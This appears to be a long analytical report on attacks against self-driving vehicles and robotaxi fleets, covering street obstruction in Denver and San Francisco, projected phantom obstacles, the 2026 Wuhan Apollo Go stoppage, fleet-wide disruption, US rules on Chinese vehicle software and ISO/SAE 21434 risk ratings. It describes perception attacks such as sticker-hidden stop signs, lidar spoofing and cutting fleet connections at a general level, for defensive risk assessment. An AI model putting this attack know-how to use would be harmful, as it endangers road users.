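Most people who have attacked robotaxis on the street knew nothing about the software and just made the cars stop. In Denver in autumn 2026, a man repeatedly pulled his Toyota in front of Waymo's cars, blocked them in with traffic cones, and threw eggs at them. A much larger stoppage in Wuhan, China, in March 2026 had no known attacker. About 100 robotaxis stopped on main roads, and other vehicles ran into some of them.

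### Cones, eggs and fire

Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026) explains that the cones trap the cars because the software treats cones as marking areas it must not enter. Waymo counted at least 30 of these attacks and reported seven to the police, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* attributes the figure of 30 to the police. There are no reports of injuries. Waymo had to take the cars out of service and spent about $2,000 on cleaning. Prosecutors declined to file charges because they saw no damage, but they are still looking for a legal way to stop the man.

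This attack used a rule that protects road workers to keep the cars where they were. The cones were real and the cars recognised them correctly, so it was not a perception attack, and a better detector would make no difference. Waymo could make its cars more willing to drive past cones, but that would make incursions like those on California's freeways more likely.

People in San Francisco had stopped driverless cars three years earlier by putting cones on their bonnets. Fortune (2024) reports that a group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged the practice in July 2023, before a vote on expanding the service. The group complained that robotaxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles. Cruise replied that obstructing its cars risked causing congestion. The group had a point about emergency vehicles. Fortune (2023) reports that the city's fire chief said her department had logged 66 incidents involving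 robotaxis since May 2022.

Robotaxis can also block a street when many gather there. NorCal Public Media describes dozens of them clogging a residential cul-de-sac. In 2025 about 50 people in San Francisco caused a similar jam as a prank when each ordered a Waymo to the same dead-end street at the same time. In response, Waymo briefly refused rides in the area.

Other attacks have destroyed cars. A crowd in San Francisco burned an empty Waymo in February 2024, and people set fire to several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that no Waymo passengers or employees were harmed in Los Angeles, though the police warned that burning batteries release toxic gases. Motor1 reports that a woman in Austin said she hurt her finger when a man grabbed her phone while a group was blocking a Waymo.

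Nobody has publicly traced an injury to a perception attack on a vehicle in service. That is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but investigators who did not look for interference could mistake a crash caused by false sensor data for an ordinary software fault.

### False obstacles

An attacker can make a car stop without standing in the road, by using false lidar echoes or a picture shown to a camera to make it detect something that is not there. This mainly endangers the people behind the car.

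Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel published the best-known camera experiments in 2020, in the paper *Phantom of the ADAS*. They projected a flat image of a person onto the road in front of a Tesla Model X with driver assistance on. The car treated the image as a pedestrian and slowed from 18 to 14 mph (29 to 23 km/h). The team also inserted a stop sign into the video on a digital billboard. The Tesla reacted to a sign that appeared for 0.42 seconds, and a camera system from the supplier Mobileye reacted to one that appeared for an eighth of a second, which a human driver could easily miss.

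The researchers attributed the Tesla's reaction to a policy of treating an obstacle as real when the car's sensors disagree, because braking for nothing is usually less harmful than hitting someone. Their proposed defence keeps that policy but adds a check on the camera image. Four small neural networks examine an object's brightness, surface, apparent depth and surroundings. Together, they distinguished nearly all the projected objects from real ones.

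These were tests on individual cars at low speed, and both systems are now several generations old. Nobody is publicly known to have caused a crash with a projected image. But cars also brake for nonexistent obstacles even without an attack. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of unexpected braking, none of which involved a reported crash or injury at the time.

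Such braking can hurt people. In November 2022, a Tesla on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge changed lanes and slowed abruptly, causing an eight-vehicle pile-up that injured nine people. The driver said the car's driver-assistance software was on, and data Tesla sent to NHTSA showed it had been active within the 30 seconds before the crash. The data do not prove that the software made the car brake, and there is no sign of an attack.

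### How much room the vehicle behind needs

Suppose a car travelling at speed *v* brakes to a halt for a false obstacle with a deceleration *a*. The driver behind, at the same speed, reacts after a time *t* and brakes with a deceleration *b*. To be sure of stopping without a collision, that driver needs a gap of at least

g = vt + v²/2b − v²/2a.

If both vehicles brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel and the driver needs only the distance covered while reacting. At 105 km/h, with a 1.5-second reaction time, that is 44 metres. If the car in front brakes at 7 m/s² and a loaded truck behind it brakes at 5 m/s², the truck needs another 24 metres, for a total of 68 metres.

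The table gives the difference in speed at the moment of impact, using the same assumptions:

| Gap in time | Gap in distance | Car behind | Loaded truck behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 29 m | 38 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 58 m | No collision | 36 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 88 m | No collision | No collision |

A truck driver keeping the two-second gap often taught to car drivers would therefore still hit the car. With a one-second gap, the 36-tonne truck would change the speed of a 2,000 kg car by about 48 km/h almost instantly, which can cause serious injuries before the car hits anything else.

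How long the false reading lasts matters a great deal. If the car brakes for only one second and then continues at its reduced speed, the truck gets about 12 metres closer before it has slowed to match. Even a one-second following gap leaves enough room for that, so a projected person who vanishes from the camera's view may cause nothing worse than a jolt. Tests on production cars have shown that some keep a sign in memory after it disappears, so a false stop sign can be more dangerous.

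Self-driving cars can be hit from behind even when no attacker is involved. Metzger (2026) reports in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* that a driver in Denver ran into a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian in August 2026, and that police cited the driver for following too closely. Westword reported that Waymo's cars had been involved in three fatal collisions. In two, a human driver struck an empty Waymo from behind, once in standstill traffic and once as it slowed to turn into a car park. The Waymos were not considered at fault. The people in the vehicle behind can still be hurt, and an attacker could cause the same kind of collision while leaving another driver to take the blame.

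### About 100 cars stop in Wuhan

The Chinese technology company Baidu runs its largest robotaxi service in Wuhan under the name Apollo Go. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of its cars stopped in the road and would not move. Police received the first reports at 8.57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 vehicles were affected (Reuters, 2026), while the Chinese news site Ifeng (July 2026) puts the number at 80 to 100.

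Some of the cars stood in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. TechNode (2026) reports several rear-end collisions and waits of up to nearly two hours. The police reported no injuries.

Passengers had different experiences. One told the Chinese news outlet Jiemian that the car had stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The doors would open, but the passenger stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, adds that an automated message attributed the stop to a "network issue" after about half an hour, and that the car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system had responded. A passenger quoted by FintecDaily (2026) reached an operator within seconds and got out safely. According to Ifeng (August 2026), the system kept disconnecting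 another passenger's emergency calls, and the passenger had to ring the customer hotline more than 20 times.

Passengers stopped on an elevated road were in danger whether they stayed in the car or got out. Another vehicle could hit the stationary car at 60 or 80 km/h, and anyone who got out would have been on foot among vehicles moving at that speed.

The stoppage is a clear example of common-cause failure. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of breaking down on a given evening. On average one would stop, and the chance of 100 stopping would be practically zero, so if 100 do stop, they almost certainly share a cause.

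When many cars stop at once for the same reason, they also overwhelm the people who are supposed to help. If an operator had ten recovery crews and each needed 15 minutes per car, a single stranded car would be freed in 15 minutes, but the last of 100 would wait two and a half hours. Emergency lines fail in the same way when 100 passengers call a centre that can answer only a few at once.

### A system fault or a lost connection

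The only official finding is preliminary. Wuhan's traffic police attributed the stoppage to a system fault and said the investigation was continuing. Baidu had not published the cause of the stoppage or the details of its repairs by early September, according to FintecDaily. Neither the police nor the company has reported any sign of an attacker.

The July article on Ifeng states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a stop intended as a minimal risk condition. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian that a communication breakdown was more likely than a failure of the driving software. The passenger's account of the Third Ring Road fits this explanation, since the car could still drive once the emergency system responded. The explanation is plausible but not established.

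If it is right, the cars had working sensors and could presumably have driven themselves to the next exit. A designer might still choose an immediate stop because remote staff can't help a car they can't reach. That choice is cautious for one car on a quiet street, but when 100 cars stop on ring roads, they block other drivers at the moment the operator is least able to remove them.

### The pause and the new Chinese standard

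Baidu's customer service confirmed on 1 April that the company had suspended Apollo Go throughout Wuhan. TechNode and Jiemian reported at the time that the service was resuming, but most of the cars were still under covers in car parks in July. China also suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months and restored them in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026).

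In early August, people could book Apollo Go again in three outlying districts of the city. FintecDaily describes a cautious, uneven return that avoided the busy centre, and in one district some users waited a long time without getting a car.

Meanwhile, China was finishing a mandatory safety standard for automated vehicles. According to Ifeng, the version submitted for approval in June required a vehicle to use its own systems to choose a reasonable course of action when communication became unstable or remote assistance failed. It could not leave the problem to remote staff. If the press account of Wuhan is correct, this clause directly addresses the failure there.

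CCTV News (2026) reports that the authorities approved the draft standard on 30 July and that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It applies to cars, buses and trucks at Levels 3 and 4. One of its drafters told Xinhua (2026) that a Level 4 vehicle seeking a minimal risk condition should move to a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. The fast lane of an elevated road is not such an area. The official summaries of the approved standard do not mention lost connections, so they do not show whether the June clause was kept unchanged.

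If a vehicle keeps driving after it loses its connection, the operator cannot order it to stop, even if an attacker has taken control of its software. A sensible compromise is to let the vehicle drive only to the nearest safe stopping place, under the control of an independent backup system.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo had a comparable failure on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of the company's cars stopped at junctions. An industry source quoted by FintecDaily says the cars in both San Francisco and Wuhan stopped to minimise risk.

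Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But it said the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

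The shared cause in San Francisco was outside the vehicles. The cars mostly handled the dark junctions correctly, and the bottleneck was a safety check that had worked well when only a few cars needed it. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the bottleneck. Operators have to test how the whole service, including its call centre and recovery crews, copes when every car needs help at once.

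The blackout also shows that an attack could stop a fleet without targeting it directly. Disabling a city's traffic lights or mobile network would stop many driverless cars as a side effect, and those cars could then get in the way of the crews sent to repair the damage.

### What a deliberate attack could add

An attacker could time a stoppage like the one in Wuhan for the evening rush hour, an evacuation or a major fire. They could also try to keep the operator from restoring service, or let it recover and then stop it again. A remote takeover of the driving controls would be worse, but blocking roads is easier. If cars stop whenever they lose their connection, an attacker only has to disrupt that connection.

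The Wuhan failure gives a rough idea of the direct harm. None of the roughly 100 stops injured anyone, which is compatible with a true injury rate of up to about 3% per stop, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, if all 4,000 cars in a fleet stopped, about 120 of the stops would injure someone, but the data are also compatible with almost none. The estimate treats the stops as independent and assumes similar roads and traffic, whereas an attacker would pick worse ones. It also excludes anyone harmed because an ambulance arrives late.

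In 2019 a team led by physicists at the Georgia Institute of Technology simulated that wider effect for Manhattan. They imagined that hackers had stopped a random share of internet-connected cars in traffic, and calculated when the street network would fall apart. A street closes when stopped cars stand across all of its lanes. If each lane is blocked with probability *q*, independently of the others, a street with *k* lanes is closed with probability

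P(closed) = qᵏ.

With *q* at 70%, a one-lane street is closed 70% of the time and a four-lane avenue 24% of the time. At first, closed streets only force detours, but beyond a critical share, the open streets no longer connect across the city. On a very large, regular grid, this happens when half of the street segments are closed at random.

The team found that stopping 20% of cars in rush hour would freeze traffic in Manhattan, and drivers could move only within small, isolated groups of streets. Stopping 10% would be enough to keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly. The researchers considered these figures conservative because the simulation left out panic and further crashes.

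Robotaxis make up far less than 10% of the traffic in any large city, so a robotaxi operator's fleet could not yet do this alone. Ordinary connected cars from one large manufacturer might come closer, if a single flaw could stop all of them while they were moving. The simulation assumed, without testing, that hackers could do that. It also stopped cars at random, which may understate what a small fleet could do, because a few dozen cars stopped on bridges and in tunnels can block routes that have no alternative.

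The team proposed dividing the cars among separate networks, so that one break-in could reach only a limited share of them. Robotaxi operators could do something similar by sending software updates to a small part of the fleet first and by using more than one mobile carrier. These measures would make it less likely that all the cars stopped within minutes of each other, although the cars could still fail from a common cause because they would all run much the same driving AI.

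### The US rule on Chinese and Russian vehicle software

The US government has banned some vehicles partly because of the risk of a fleet-wide attack. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in 2024 that a foreign adversary could shut down or take control of all its vehicles in the United States at the same time. In January 2025 the Commerce Department adopted a rule on connected vehicles with links to China or Russia. It bans their driving software and wireless connection software from model year 2027, and the connection hardware from model year 2030. The government also cited the risk of spying, since such cars collect a lot of data.

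The rule is already affecting sales. Polestar, a Swedish brand under Chinese control, says it has to stop selling cars in the United States from model year 2027 (Revell, *Polestar banned from US market under rule targeting China-linked connected vehicles*, June 2026). Ford has asked for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV it builds in China (AsiaOne, *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses*, 2026).

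Such a ban is aimed at fleet-wide attacks in which a hostile government orders a manufacturer to misuse its access. No such attack is publicly known, but a manufacturer that can update a car's software could do far more than an outsider, and inspectors would struggle to find a hidden command in advance. The rule does little about outsiders who exploit a flaw. It would not have excluded the manufacturer of the Jeep that researchers took over in 2015, and the San Francisco stoppage involved an American operator. The 2025 rule also applies only to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (4.5 tonnes), so it leaves out the heavy trucks that could do the most damage in a collision.

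Congress may soon go further. On 2 December 2026, four lawmakers from both parties announced an agreement on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would ban Chinese vehicles altogether. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026) presents the bill as a way to strengthen the American car industry, so security is not its only purpose. The bans would begin to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026), and would last until at least 2042. Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* reports that the House of Representatives will vote in the second week of December and that the bill needs a two-thirds majority there. Neither chamber had passed it by 4 December, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked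 vehicles* (2026), and the 2025 rule remains in force.

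## Ranking attacks and research by the harm they could do

Carmakers already have a standard way to decide which attacks matter most. ISO/SAE 21434, published in August 2021, covers a vehicle's security from design to scrapping. In its central procedure, a threat analysis and risk assessment, engineers rate how much harm an attack could do and how easy it would be, then combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. This gives a reasonable first ranking of attacks on driving AI, but it can assign the same value to dangers of very different size.

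### How the standard rates an attack

The engineers first list what needs protection, such as the messages that control the brakes. For each item, they describe damage scenarios, such as a collision after the car brakes hard for no reason. They then work out the attack paths, or sequences of steps, that could lead to each scenario.

They rate each scenario's impact on safety, money, operation and privacy separately, as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Bühl's *Asset Identification and Impact Rating*, written from the viewpoint of a company that sells software for these analyses, discusses the standard's worked example about headlamps. The example rates a frontal collision as severe. In another scenario, the main beam fails to dip and blinds oncoming drivers, so the safety rating also covers other road users.

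Attack feasibility has four levels, from very low to high. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes three ways to rate it. Engineers can judge how remotely the attacker can act, use a general scoring formula for software flaws, or add up points for the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment that the attack needs. If several attack paths lead to the same damage, engineers use the rating of the easiest path. They commonly rate an attack that needs several steps by its hardest step.

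The standard offers an example matrix for combining the ratings, which Merola, Bernardeschi and Lami (2024), in *A Risk Assessment Framework Based on Fuzzy Logic for Automotive Systems*, reproduce:

| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

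The company then decides whether to remove the source of the risk, reduce the risk, share it through insurance or contracts, or accept it.

### How engineers rate accidental faults

The safety ratings come from three scales in ISO 26262, an older standard for accidental malfunctions. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are or may be fatal. Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault could hurt someone. Controllability runs from C0, where people can generally avert the harm, to C3, where they usually cannot.

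Together, the three ratings determine how rigorously engineers have to develop the part, from level A to the strictest level, D. Leaving aside the zero classes, adding the three class numbers gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. A fault that turns the wheel at motorway speed might rate S3, E4 and C3, a total of 10. If the same fault could occur only during parking, it might rate S1, E3 and C1, a total of 5.

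ISO/SAE 21434 uses attack feasibility instead of exposure. This makes sense when an attacker can wait for the most dangerous moment, but less sense when the harm also depends on chance. Stickers on a stop sign injure someone only if another road user is crossing when the car fails to stop, and the example matrix does not account for that.

The matrix also has no separate rating for controllability. An assessor could choose a lower impact rating because a driver would probably intervene, but the final number would not show this. If the manufacturer later removed the driver, somebody would have to remember to change the rating.

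Many failures of driving AI involve no malfunction. In the Cruise collision, every part worked roughly as specified. A third standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers of this kind, such as a sensor that performs poorly in rain. Merola and colleagues note that the standard mentions attacks as a possible cause of dangerous behaviour but does not specifically address them. A perception attack therefore concerns both the safety team, which knows when the sensors fail, and the security team, which knows what an attacker might do.

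### What UN Regulation 155 requires

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but UN Regulation 155 makes much of the same work compulsory. A manufacturer needs an approved cybersecurity management system before it can get approval for a new type of vehicle. Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues write in *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats* that following the standard is the industry's main way to show that it complies with the regulation. The manufacturer must also watch for attacks on vehicles already sold and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

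The UN published the regulation in March 2021, and it became mandatory in some countries in July 2022, as Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci note in *A Comparative Analysis of UNECE WP.29 R155 and ISO/SAE 21434*. The European Union applied it to new vehicle types from that month and to all new vehicles from July 2024. Japan also applies it, but the United States does not use the UN approval system. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator's general guidance on vehicle security is voluntary.

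Neither the regulation nor the standard prescribes a single rating process, so Fowler and Maple (2022), in *Affected Vehicle Population in Automotive Cyber Risk Assessments*, expect assessments to vary between manufacturers and their suppliers. Two compliant companies could give the same attack different risk values.

### Four attacks side by side

The ratings in this table are illustrative. They come from applying the example matrix to the public evidence, and a manufacturer with inside knowledge might rate the attacks differently. The points follow a scale that Abouelnaga and Jakobs list, but with the two easiest bands merged to leave four levels. More points mean a harder attack. Up to 13 points is high feasibility, 14 to 19 is medium, 20 to 24 is low, and 25 or more is very low.

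| Attack | Time + expertise + knowledge + access + equipment | Feasibility | Safety impact | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote takeover of a driverless fleet | 19 + 8 + 7 + 0 + 4 = 38 | Very low | Severe | 2 |
| Stop sign hidden with stickers | 10 + 6 + 7 + 0 + 0 = 23 | Low | Severe | 3 |
| Obstacle hidden from a lidar | 10 + 6 + 0 + 1 + 7 = 24 | Low | Severe | 3 |
| Fleet-wide stop through a lost connection | 10 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 19 | Medium | Major | 3 |

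The remote takeover rates as severe because an attacker who controls the steering at 105 km/h can kill people inside and outside the vehicle. It scores many points for difficulty because it would probably take several experts more than six months and require confidential knowledge of the vehicle. Access adds no points, however, because the fleet is always connected. No published test has combined remote access with dangerous control at speed.

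A car that runs a stop sign can cause a fatal side-on collision, so hiding a stop sign from the car's detector is also a severe attack. Anyone can print stickers and put them on a sign, but the attack that reliably made a simulated car run the stop line required knowledge of the detector's inner workings. Most attempts without that knowledge failed on production cars.

The risk value of 3 applies only to stickers. Knocking the sign over causes the same damage and scores almost no points for difficulty, and the rating uses the easiest attack path. For a car that must see a sign to stop, the damage scenario therefore has a risk value of 5 whether or not stickers work, so a manufacturer would not lower the value by making its detector resist them. This restates the argument by Gilmer and colleagues in the standard's terms.

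Hiding an obstacle from the lidar is rated severe because the car could hit a pedestrian at full speed. The attack needs specially built equipment and months of skilled work, but the attacker can buy many lidar models and study them. The feasibility rating is close to a boundary, so if the target used a lidar that is not on sale, three extra points for restricted knowledge would move the attack to very low feasibility and lower its risk value to 2. A second sensor can also lower the feasibility. If the car brakes whenever either its lidar or its camera reports a person, the attacker has to defeat both, and the rating is based on the harder task.

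The fleet-wide stop's rating of major is based on the failure in Wuhan, where about 100 cars stopped in traffic without any reported injuries. An assessor who expected a truck to hit one of the stopped cars could reasonably choose severe, which would raise the risk value to 4. The feasibility rating assumes that cars stop when they lose their connection, so the attacker only has to disrupt it.

An insider could reach many vehicles much more easily than an outsider. Fowler and Maple's list of 27 vehicle security incidents includes a 2010 case in which a former employee of a Texas dealership remotely disabled a number of its customers' cars. The dealership had fitted the cars with devices that could keep them from starting, in case buyers stopped paying. The devices could not stop a moving car, so the direct danger was small, but the case shows that a person with a working password may need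 no technical skill to attack many vehicles.

### One death and many deaths

Three of the four attacks have a risk value of 3, and the fourth, which could kill the most people, has a lower value. Part of the reason is that the severity scale ends at S3, so a scenario with one death is in the same top severity class as a scenario with fifty.

This can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose one attack would kill one person and has a 10% chance of happening in a given year, while another would kill 500 people and has a 0.1% chance. The first causes 0.1 expected deaths a year and the second 0.5. Yet if their feasibility ratings reflected those chances, the matrix could give the first a risk value of 5 and the second a 2.

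Engineers knew about this problem before the standard existed. EVITA, a European research project that ended in 2011, used a severity scale with an extra class for life-threatening or fatal injuries in several vehicles. The extra class distinguishes one crash from many, but two crashes and two hundred still get the same rating.

Fowler and Maple suggest rating how many vehicles an attack could affect. They judged that 20 of the 27 incidents on their list could affect at least every vehicle of one model, and two more could affect a fleet. Their example scale, based on British registrations in 2021, rates a million or more vehicles as severe and fewer than 25,000 as negligible. On that scale, an attack on the recalled Jeeps would rate as severe and an attack on a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis as negligible, even if the attacker could steer every robotaxi. Fowler and Maple accept that a safety rating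 can override the count. A scale for driverless fleets would need lower thresholds, because an attacker would have more control over each vehicle.

Jayaratne and colleagues propose counting the people in each injury class instead. An entry such as "S3: 2, S2: 4, S1: 1" would record two people with the gravest injuries, four with severe ones and one with lighter ones. They simulate how an attack spreads through traffic and estimate injuries from the change in each vehicle's speed. If two vehicles with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ and speeds *v*₁ and *v*₂ collide at an angle *θ* and lock together, the change for the first is

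Δv₁ = m₂/(m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos θ).

In a rear-end collision the angle is zero, so the square root is the difference in speed. If a 36-tonne truck hits a 2-tonne car while travelling 50 km/h faster, the car's speed changes by about 47 km/h and the truck's by less than 3 km/h. This approach accounts for weight, speed and the number of people hurt. Its results are only as accurate as the simulation, but other researchers can check a simulation more easily than an expert's impression of what "severe" means.

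### When feasibility changes

A risk value can become outdated even if the vehicle doesn't change. If someone turned the lidar attack into a ready-made device that a moderately skilled person could learn to use in a week, the total might fall from 24 points to 9: one for time, three for expertise, none for knowledge, one for access and four for equipment. Feasibility would then rise from low to high and the risk value from 3 to 5, although a collision would be no more harmful than before.

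Manufacturers therefore have to repeat the assessment after a car goes on sale. A car may stay on the road for 15 years or more, so a severe attack that is very hard today deserves more attention than a value of 2 would normally get. This is especially true if a defence would need new hardware, such as a second lidar, because software updates can fix only some weaknesses.

Feasibility also leaves out motive. Knocking over a stop sign is extremely easy, yet few people do it to hurt anyone. The points suit an attacker with limited means, but Abouelnaga and Jakobs note that an organisation planning mass terrorism would not lack resources. A government might have both the resources for the 38-point takeover and a reason to attempt it. An assessor could rate the same attack separately for a vandal, a criminal group and a hostile state.

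The boundaries between levels also distort ratings. Merola and colleagues point out that very different attacks can receive the same value, while scores of 24 and 25 points lead to different values. Their alternative uses fuzzy logic to let a rating belong partly to two neighbouring levels, and it shows the uncertainty as a spread around the result. It agreed with the usual method on an example from the standard, but it cannot supply missing evidence about whether an attack works.

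*PSP Framework* (2023) criticises the standard's predefined models because their fixed weights make them hard to adapt to vehicle networks. Companies that choose their own weights could respond to new tools faster, but their results would be harder to compare. A better compromise would be a shared scale with public reasons and a review date for each rating.

### What researchers have studied

If researchers ranked attacks by the harm they could do, much of their work would be on attacks on whole fleets and heavy trucks, and on what vehicles do at traffic speed. Two surveys suggest that they have mostly studied other things. The table compares the 2022 survey by Shen and colleagues with *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

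| | Shen and colleagues | Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 53 | 21 |
| Work on perception | Over 86% | 13 papers |
| Work on end-to-end driving | At most 6.2% | 7 papers |
| Work on prediction or planning | None | 1 paper |
| Tests of the whole vehicle | 16 of 63 entries (25.4%) | All, by selection |
| Papers with defences | 8 | Not counted |

Shen and colleagues counted a paper more than once if it covered several targets, so there are more entries than papers. Of the 53 papers, 48 presented new attacks, whereas research on drones was split almost equally between attacks and defences. Only 7.4% of the work on camera-based object detection, the most popular target, tested the whole vehicle, while all the attack studies in a comparable survey of drones did.

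For the newer survey, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues started with 9,748 search results from January 2017 to January 2024. They kept only the 21 papers in which researchers attacked a deep-learning model and reported what the vehicle then did. Eighteen concerned cars, three concerned drones, and none concerned trucks. Most used simulators. Only one reported a collision with a pedestrian, though pedestrians are among the least protected road users.

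These strict criteria affect the counts. The survey found no attacks on localisation, presumably because the best-known ones exploit conventional software that combines position estimates, not a deep-learning model. It also excluded some lidar research because the attacks interfere with a sensor without targeting a model. The two surveys used different rules, so the difference between 16 entries and 21 papers is not a measure of how fast the field has grown. Neither count covers the closed-loop tests of the past two years.

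Most attacks in both surveys assumed that the attacker knew the model's inner workings. Only six of the 54 attack entries in the earlier survey involved breaking into software or tampering with a model's training, although such access is the most plausible way to reach a whole fleet. Researchers on driving AI may have left break-ins to specialists in vehicle networks, so the gap is probably smaller across all security research. But that still leaves few people studying what a driving model does after an intruder has reached it.

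### The busiest attack was not the most harmful

A closed-loop study from November 2026, *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, shows why researchers should measure harm directly. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues simulated 1,870 vehicles that share their position and speed by radio. Of these, 374 sent false or otherwise disruptive messages, and 150 non-attacking vehicles adjusted their speed based on the messages they received. The team tested nine groups of attacks separately and then all together.

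| Case | Messages from attackers | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 66 |
| Flooding with messages | 234,637 | 65 |
| False speed reports | 117,599 | 105 |
| All nine groups together | 126,555 | 66 |

Flooding produced twice as many messages as false speed reports but no increase in collisions. In one crash, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second (166 km/h). The car behind acted on the report, accelerated from near standstill and hit the stationary car two seconds later at about 24 km/h.

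Even counting collisions can miss part of an attack's effect. With all nine groups together, the number of collisions was the same as without an attack, but near misses, in which two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding, rose from 794 to 859. The study also traced an indirect effect, in which a false report made one car start moving, and that car's truthful report of its own movement made another car accelerate. Deleting the false message afterwards would not have undone the second car's reaction.

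The simulation probably overstates the danger. Gaber and colleagues turned off message security. They also turned off the simulator's usual check for a safe following speed while a car was obeying a command from its radio applications. A real car's own sensors should detect a stationary vehicle ahead. The team also used only one traffic scenario and one set of random seeds. If collisions were independent random events, a count of 66 would typically vary by about eight from run to run, so the small rises and falls for the other groups may be due to chance. The rise to 105 is harder to explain that way. In 17 of those collisions, at least one car was acting on a false message, though this does not prove that the message caused the crash.

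### Tests at traffic speed

The ratings for the hidden stop sign and hidden obstacle depend mainly on whether an error in one component makes the whole vehicle crash. Closed-loop tests at traffic speed would reduce that uncertainty more than another attack on a detector alone. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that a component-level success rate of up to 98% may still not be enough to affect object tracking. They also tested stop-sign attacks under 45 combinations of speed, weather and light, and found that the detector results often contradicted the whole-vehicle results.

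The usual objection to testing attacks on whole vehicles is cost. Shen and colleagues estimate that a suitable research vehicle costs about $250,000, before adding a test site, engineering work and safety precautions. They recommend running most tests in simulation and using real vehicles to check the simulator, because the attacks they compared had similar results in both. A sensible programme would use a simulator to find the most dangerous speeds and distances, then repeat those few cases on a closed road with a soft dummy. Heavy trucks should come early because they need more distance to brake and whole-vehicle tests on them are lacking.

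### Defences that prevent more harm than they cause

A defence should be judged by the collisions it prevents and the needless stops it adds. Suppose that attacks on a fleet would cause *A* serious injuries a year and a defence prevents a share *p* of them. The defence also causes *F* false stops a year, each with a probability *q* of leading to a serious injury. It reduces injuries only if

A × p > F × q.

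In an example with invented numbers, a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and would suffer five serious injuries from attacks. A defence that prevents 80% of them prevents four injuries. If it also makes a car stop hard for no reason once every 10,000 miles, it causes 20,000 false stops a year. If one in 2,000 of those leads to a serious injury, the defence injures ten people. To break even, it could cause at most one false stop every 25,000 miles. Attacks are rare compared with ordinary driving, so in general even a low rate of false alarms can cause more harm than a high rate of detection prevents.

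A defence must also work fast enough to leave the car room to brake. Of the eight papers with defences in Shen and colleagues' survey, four showed or implied a negligible delay, and only three tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it. Newer test platforms allow better scoring. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that measures perception errors alongside collisions, the share of the route completed and how smoothly the car drives.

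### What the vehicle does after detecting an attack

Most defences in the 2022 survey look for inconsistencies, such as between two sensors' readings. They can raise an alarm, but the vehicle must still respond to it. Stopping immediately may be right on a quiet street but dangerous on an elevated road, as Wuhan showed. Continuing at full speed could kill a pedestrian hidden by the attack.

Researchers should test attack detectors together with the vehicle's response to an alarm. Slowing down is a promising response because reducing speed from 60 to 40 km/h shortens the braking distance from about 20 metres to nine, even if the vehicle never identifies the problem. Tests should also cover attackers who trigger alarms deliberately, many alarms at the same time, and the minutes after a collision. This work would be useful even if attacks remained rare, because dirty sensors and lost connections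 require many of the same responses.

### Limits on how far one breach spreads

No defense is certain to keep every attacker out, so operators should limit how many vehicles one breach can reach. If a fleet of 4,000 vehicles were split into ten equal groups, each with its own passwords, cryptographic keys and update server, an attacker who broke into one group would reach 400 vehicles. That could reduce the number of possible victims by 90%. Under the standard's example matrix, though, the impact would be rated severe both before and after the split, so the manufacturer's rating would not reflect the improvement. This is a practical reason to include the number of vehicles or people affected in the rating.

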